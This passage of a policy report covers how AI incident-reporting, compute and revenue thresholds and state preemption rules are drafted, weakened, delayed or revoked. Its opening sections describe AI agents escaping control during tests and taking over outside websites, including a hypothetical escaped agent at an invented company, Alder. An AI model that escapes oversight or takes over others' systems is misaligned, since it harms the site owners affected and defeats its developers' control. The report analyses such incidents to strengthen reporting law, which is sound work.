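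It is unclear whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. A Commission spokesperson discussing the takeover said officials had received an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the takeover. The spokesperson may have been referring to the Hugging Face report. Outsiders can't check because the reports are confidential.

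The developers' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used only for such work. Both of the summer's best-known incidents happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in October said the exemption covered them. On this reading, the duty to report depends on the release date, which the company chooses. A company would not have to tell the AI Office about an agent that escaped the day before its model went on sale, but might have to report within five days if the escape happened a day later.

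There are three replies. The first is that the Act's exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world. This reply is weak because the Act defines the phrase as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, which does not fit an accident well. The second is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is more promising, but it concerns the duty to assess risks more than the duty to report incidents.

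The third reply covers an escaped agent that ran on an unreleased version of a model already on sale. The Commission could apply its rule that a developer's later changes belong to the same model, and argue that the model had long been on the market. A model from a new training run would still be exempt.

Lawmakers seem to have written the exemption without escaping agents in mind. It covers university prototypes as well as OpenAI's, and lawmakers had good reason not to regulate every experiment. But it now mostly benefits the incumbents, because they are the companies that run large numbers of powerful agents internally. GovAI recommends extending reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

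### What happened to car-crash reports

American road safety has a longer record of how companies respond to a reporting threshold they dislike. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order requiring manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A company had to report a driver-assistance crash if the system had been on within 30 seconds of impact and at least one of these had happened: someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The first report was due one day after the company learned of the crash.

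This trigger is much harder to dispute than California's. Whether a tow truck came is a matter of fact, and the company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame. NHTSA used the reports to open investigations that led to several recalls.

Reuters calculated that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal driver-assistance crashes reported up to October 2024. Tesla objected, with some justification, that the figures were misleading. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some rivals learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA had warned readers against comparing manufacturers for this reason. An AI developer that logs everything its agents do would have the same objection to being compared with one that barely monitors them, so a reporting law should probably specify how closely companies must monitor their systems. GovAI's brief recommends specifying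 what data they must preserve.

In December 2024 Reuters reported that President-elect Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the order. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had spent more than $250 million on the election. The main association of other carmakers had also called the order burdensome.

NHTSA kept the order but loosened it in April 2025, effective that June. A driver-assistance crash is no longer reportable just because a vehicle was towed. The first report is due after five days instead of one, and operators of self-driving cars need not report minor crashes that do less than $1,000 of damage. The agency presented the changes as cutting unnecessary paperwork. The request on record, to abolish the order, failed, and Tesla does not ask for the tow-truck change in any published letter. The changes still moved in the direction the companies wanted, at a time when the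 head of the most affected company was working in the White House.

Reports no longer cover crashes that disable a car but don't fire an airbag or put anyone in hospital. For driver assistance, these crashes are close to near misses, and nobody outside the companies now has a full count of them. The new rule in June 2025 also makes trends hard to interpret, because a later fall in reports could mean safer cars or just the change in reporting.

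Companies could also limit what the public learned. The order lets them mark crash descriptions as confidential business information, and Tesla did so routinely. Readers of the public database could see that a Tesla had crashed with driver assistance on, but not how the crash happened.

### Employees as a second source

If a company misclassifies an incident, the people who work there are the most likely to know. Whistleblower protection gives regulators a source the company does not control, if the law protects the right people for reporting the right things.

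*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final amendment limited the bill's own protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes made for the opposition. The San Francisco Public Press notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and one of its sources said companies wanted to reduce the risk of bad publicity and leaked trade secrets.

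The whistleblower provisions that remained in SB 53 still offer some protection. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* explains that any employee may report that the company is violating SB 53 or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California already protected employees who report violations of law, so that protection automatically covers violations of any new legal duty. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, gives failure to report a critical safety incident as an example of a violation employees can report. Only safety staff can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

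The harm condition narrowed both company reporting and whistleblower protection. Because Alder's escape isn't a critical safety incident, Alder breaks no reporting duty by keeping quiet, and an ordinary engineer who tells the attorney general about it can't point to a violation of that duty. She might be protected if Alder had also ignored its own safety framework. A member of the safety team has to believe, with reasonable cause, that Alder's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which is hard to conclude from a few lines in a log.

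The EU protects a wider group of people. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees. But this protection too depends on a breach, so the research exemption may remove it along with the duty.

Companies can also discourage disclosure by contract. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. A company that restricts its incident logs to a small team also has fewer potential whistleblowers, because employees can tell a regulator only what they know.

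Outsiders have done much of the incident reporting. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, companies that AI agents had breached, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. California lets the public file incident reports with its emergency-services office, which must review developers' reports and is authorised, but not required, to review those from the public.

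### Who controls an incident report

Legislators wrote the definitions, and in California they narrowed them to satisfy the bill's opponents. New York and Illinois then adopted essentially the narrowed version, much as they had with the 10^26 threshold. The EU's definition is older and vaguer, which leaves more of the decision about what counts to companies and their lawyers.

The developer produces nearly all of the evidence. It owns the logs, decides how closely to monitor its agents and makes the first judgement about severity. The main exception is an incident with an outside victim, who can disclose it independently. Hugging Face, for example, could have gone public whatever OpenAI did. If an agent escapes without touching anyone else's systems, only the developer has a record of it.

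Incident reporting rules exempt types of events more than types of firms, since even small frontier developers have to report. The exemptions useful to an incumbent cover cases where a model escapes control without causing harm, deception during tests designed to elicit it and, in the EU, research before release. A start-up can use them too, but it runs fewer agents and so has less need of them.

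SB 53's annual review could help update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law, but it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so correcting what Wiener calls a mistake will take another bill. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), but an agency cannot rewrite a statute's definition. The Commission can reinterpret "serious incident" in guidelines without a vote, though a court could disagree. Any new duty in the Code would bind only the companies that sign it.

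## How are triggers changed or cancelled after they are enacted?

A company that loses the argument over a trigger can try again once the law is in force. Officials can revise a trigger, postpone it or decline to enforce it. A president can revoke one created by executive order, and Congress can override one set by state law. These later attempts usually get less public attention than the original bill did, and they can succeed even if the original definition was sound.

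### Updating the threshold in Brussels and Sacramento

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the European Commission must keep the 10^25 threshold current through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission writes using power granted by legislators. According to the text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. A company that wants the threshold raised to 10^26 therefore has to persuade the Commission and then avoid a veto, while a company that likes the current threshold only needs the Commission to do nothing, which neither body can veto.

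The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The panel may send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu, an online copy of the Act). The criteria for designation include the model's capabilities and how many businesses use it. In principle, then, the Commission could still designate a firm's model even if the firm's lobbyists got the threshold raised.

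The designation power was slow to become usable. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts during the first year, when it had few formal enforcement tools. But it appointed the panel's 60 experts only in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), so for about ten months there was no panel to send alerts. The Commission's internal note of February 2026 made the threshold review a priority but put systemic-risk criteria among the less urgent items, as LexisNexis reported. If these are the criteria for designation, officials were giving the threshold, which Microsoft wanted to raise, precedence over the power to designate capable models below it.

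California has no equivalent power. Maldonado points out that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. A recommendation to change the definition has no effect until legislators pass a bill.

Companies have reasons to want an ageing threshold raised, and safety advocates have reasons to want it lowered, though in most years few people outside the industry will ask for a change. A power to update the threshold makes either change easier, so whether it suits incumbents depends on who is asking.

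There is still a good case for giving officials this power. In *Congress Should Do Something*, LawAI researcher Bullock (2026) argues that rulemaking turns a vague duty into a real one. He gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework. California has no realistic way to demand more, but an agency with the power to set minimum standards could. He notes, however, that the power achieves little if the officials who hold it don't care, and he doubts that the current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would make it a priority.

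Maldonado wants CAISI, the federal testing centre, to develop a capability-based definition of frontier models and update it regularly, "in consultation with the private sector". That would fix the outdated number, but each update would give companies another chance to influence the definition. The Center for Data Innovation, which published the proposal, belongs to a think tank that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft help to fund. The think tank denies that funding determines its conclusions, and the argument about outdated numbers is good regardless of who makes it.

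### A ratchet in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill whose thresholds a Commerce official could raise but apparently not lower, shows how an update power can favour one side. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Suppose the three invented companies have had the same revenue and spending for three years:

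| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $120 billion | $60 million | $180 million |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $30 billion | $4.5 billion | $600 million |
| Tier | Very large | Large | Neither |

This result is sensible because it covers Birch, the rich laboratory with few sales that California's revenue test mostly misses, and leaves out Cedar. But if the official raised the revenue floor for large developers from $50 million to $100 million, Birch would drop out. If the official raised the upper spending threshold from $10 billion to $40 billion, Alder would no longer have to retain an independent verifier. The official could make either change without a vote in Congress.

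The official would have to take public comments first, and the thresholds are supposed to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, so a court might reject a blatant favour. Spending thresholds will also probably need raising more often than lowering. Still, the restriction may be new. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for the June draft that preceded the bill, described a power of "updating key statutory definitions" without mentioning direction. The difference may only reflect how her staff summarised the two texts, and nobody is on record asking for the restriction.

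### What happened to Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He needed no vote or public consultation, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and reverse anything that conflicted with his own policy.

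| What depended on the order | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reports to the government on training runs above 10^26 FLOP | The duty ended |
| The Commerce Department's detailed reporting rule, proposed in September 2024 | The department never finished it |
| Guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI | The White House budget office replaced it in April 2025 |
| The US AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department kept it and renamed it CAISI |
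| The 10^26 figure | California, New York and Illinois put it in statutes |

The institute had staff, agreements with developers and work that the new administration also wanted done. A finished reporting rule would probably have outlasted the order, because an agency normally has to propose the repeal of a final rule, take comments and give reasons a court can review.

Companies and investors had criticised the order, but a campaign promise is a simpler explanation for its end. In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel it, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz endorsed him that July, partly because of AI policy. Their endorsement came seven months too late to explain his promise, though the founders may have made him more likely to keep it.

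### Rules that nobody enforces

A government can also leave a trigger in place and not enforce it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models. One part required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

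Nvidia and Oracle had publicly attacked the rule in January, so the outcome matches what they had already asked for. But they mainly objected to the limits on chips, which several foreign governments had also complained about. The 10^26 trigger for weights seems to have been cancelled along with the rest of the rule, without anyone having to argue that it was a bad trigger.

Non-enforcement is hard to challenge, because courts are reluctant to tell an agency which cases to bring. Liability is much less vulnerable to non-enforcement, since an injured person can sue whatever the government's priorities are.

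### The Digital Omnibus and the price of late standards

The EU postponed its high-risk rules rather than cancelling them. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* moved the compliance date for providers of AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

Companies had publicly asked for a delay. In June 2025 the Brussels trade association of the large American companies called for a pause. In July more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, wrote to the Commission to request a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk rules and on the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to take effect a month later. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one.

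The companies got a 16-month delay for the listed uses, a 12-month delay for regulated products and no delay for general-purpose models. This mostly helps firms that sell or use AI systems. The duties that matter most to the developers of leading models started on time, and the Commission's power to enforce them also started on schedule a year later.

EU legislators gave a different reason for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. This is true, and it would have been unfair to penalise a small company for failing to meet a standard that didn't exist. But the explanation does not rule out industry influence. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, points out that the AI Act leaves key details to private standards bodies, where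 industry often dominates. There is no evidence that companies stalled the standards on purpose, but they would have had little reason to hurry, because the late standards became an argument for postponing the Act's deadline.

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus narrowed one of the high-risk triggers, the definition of a "safety component" in a product. An AI system now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. The recital excludes systems meant solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance. A manufacturer's description of its own system can therefore affect whether the system is high-risk. The legislators also moved machinery from the main high-risk regime to its own safety law, under which matching requirements must be adopted by August 2028.

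The delay also gives established sellers longer to use the Act's exemption for products already on the market. Selling one unit before the duties begin exempts every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Suppose Alder sells one copy of a recruitment system on 30 November 2027, and a newcomer launches a similar one three days later. Alder can sell another 10,000 copies under the old rules, while the newcomer must complete a conformity assessment before selling any. Few companies leave AI software unchanged for long, so Alder's advantage may fade, but it would have a reason to describe its next update as minor.

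Reopening a statute is risky for companies too. Legislators used the same law to add a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

### Three attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but only Congress, or an agency using powers from Congress, can make such law. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Addicting Info's guide *Who gets to regulate AI?* The moratorium would have replaced state rules with, in Bullock's words, "essentially nothing". It resembled the overriding of state mortgage laws, which Carpenter and Moss gave as an example of corrosive capture.

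On 11 December 2025, Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones and set conditions that could cost those states some of their federal broadband money. The order does not cancel any state law. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each federal move against state AI laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

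Pressure can narrow a trigger without cancelling it. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and then delayed it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. A month later Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that applies to technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and the like. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but industry had been complaining about the law for two years. The department argued that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to consider race and sex, an argument that would not work against a compute threshold.

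The third attempt was a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In return, large developers would have had federal duties modelled on those in California, New York and Illinois, plus assessments by licensed outside verifiers. The draft would have preserved state laws on the deployment and use of AI, and product liability and other common-law claims.

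The bar's reach was uncertain. Trahan's office named the three frontier laws, a California law on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarks. Bullock said there was no firm precedent because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He thought a court would probably read the phrase as covering more than the frontier laws. He called the federal part of the draft the best attempt so far, but thought the whole draft was worse than nothing until its sponsors narrowed the preemption.

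The sponsors narrowed the draft's preemption of state law in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill bars states only from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it regulates: transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* credits criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft and now supports the bill. By the standard this report applies to companies, this is good evidence that a consumer group shaped the text, because the group made a public request, the text changed to match, and the sponsor acknowledged it. However, the summary of the new bill gives no expiry date for the preemption, which in the draft would have lapsed after three years.

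Congress had not passed a preemption law by late October. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced, and Democrats are set to control both chambers of that Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### The case for one national standard

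Companies want a single standard partly for their own convenience, but it has better arguments in its favor. The sponsors wrote that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). If a model can help someone attack a power grid, people in Ohio have as much reason as people in California to want it tested.

Differing state laws can also protect incumbents, because the fixed costs of complying with each law add up. Ten laws that each cost any developer $500,000 a year would together cost Cedar about 8% of its revenue and Alder about 0.01%. Trahan's office cites a real example, California's law on training-data summaries, which applies to developers of every size.

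Bullock argues that serious oversight of frontier AI may require classified information and hundreds of specialists, which the federal government can assemble but Illinois cannot. He adds that Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules for its audits, whereas a federal agency could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke bad auditors' licences.

The FRONTIER Act would also be stricter than California's law in several respects.

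| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Size test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable, with no harm condition in the summary |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
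| Outside audit | None | Yearly for large developers |

The change in the third row would correct what Senator Wiener called a mistake in his own law. Under the federal definition, Alder would probably have to report the agent that escaped but did no damage.

The patchwork argument, however, is weakest for the laws the FRONTIER Act targets. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, so a developer that complies in one state has done much of the work for the others. States also correct one another. Illinois adopted an audit requirement a year after California dropped its own, and a moratorium would have made the Illinois requirement pointless.

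A single federal law would give companies one place to lobby instead of fifty. That is a real danger, but the state-by-state system protects against it less than one might expect, because the harm condition that California added for the bill's opponents spread to two more states without anyone having to win the argument again. A national law would be worth the risk if it set a minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act instead sets a ceiling on new state duties in its areas, although state attorneys general could help enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

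### Lobbying and campaign money

Preemption was one of the main subjects of AI lobbying in Washington in 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI that year, which was 26% of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than in 2022 (Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026)). Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

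Everything-PR's *Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation and What They Actually Want* lists Meta's federal lobbying for 2025 at $26.3 million, Amazon's at $17.9 million, Alphabet's at $13.1 million and Microsoft's at $9.4 million. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on tax and privacy. The specialist developers spend less but are catching up. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both company records, while Meta spent $7.1 million (Axios' *AI+ Government*). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.1 million and Meta $5.9 million. In Brussels, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to SOMO.

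Campaign spending is larger still. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, described a $100 million election effort by industry executives in favour of preemption. The effort involves super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give money to candidates.

Supporters of AI regulation have money too, though less than its opponents. AI safety advocates have set up super PACs (Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*). Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, so incumbents are funding both sides. Music companies and songwriters also lobby heavily. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, but it is interested in copyright more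 than in frontier models.

Personal access can matter more than lobbying totals. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the aides met executives from Google, Nvidia and Dell. Those on the trip included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and aides to two leaders of the Democrats' AI task force. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft AI bill four days after the aides returned, and the trade association praised it.

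The trip is a clear case of privileged access, but poor evidence of influence over the draft. The sponsors had negotiated its 269 pages for months, so few of those pages can have been written during the four-day trip. The association's members had lobbied for preemption, limits on liability and voluntary safety standards. The draft gave them preemption, but it preserved liability claims and made the safety duties compulsory. Seven weeks later, the sponsors cut back the preemption.

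So far, the companies that want preemption have gained little in Congress for the money they spent. They lost the Senate vote by 98 votes, and the current bill includes audits that some of them opposed in California. They may have gained more from the White House, where one order required no votes. Lobbying totals also can't show what companies prevented, such as a stricter bill that nobody introduced.

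### Which triggers last

How easily a trigger can be cancelled depends more on its legal form than on its subject. The same 10^26 threshold was removed from an executive order overnight, went unenforced in an export rule and remains law in three states.

| Route | Most durable | Least durable |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Dollar and compute figures in statutes | Counting rules in guidelines, and thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks |
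| Non-enforcement | Liability, because injured people can sue | Duties that only one agency can enforce |
| Revocation | Statutes | Executive orders and voluntary commitments |
| Delay | Triggers already in force that need no further standards | High-risk categories that depend on unfinished standards |
| Federal displacement | Ordinary liability, and state rules on how people use AI | State rules on frontier developers |

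Compute and revenue tests are less vulnerable to delay because companies can apply them the day the law takes effect. Capability tests and audits need protocols, qualified testers and often a new office, any of which can be late. A legislature can reduce this risk by writing a simple default test into the statute that applies if a deadline is missed, so that the duty is not postponed.

Liability is the trigger best protected from displacement because both the June draft and the July bill would leave general tort law in place. State incident reporting is among the least protected because the FRONTIER Act covers it directly, but this may be one case where the public would benefit from the replacement.
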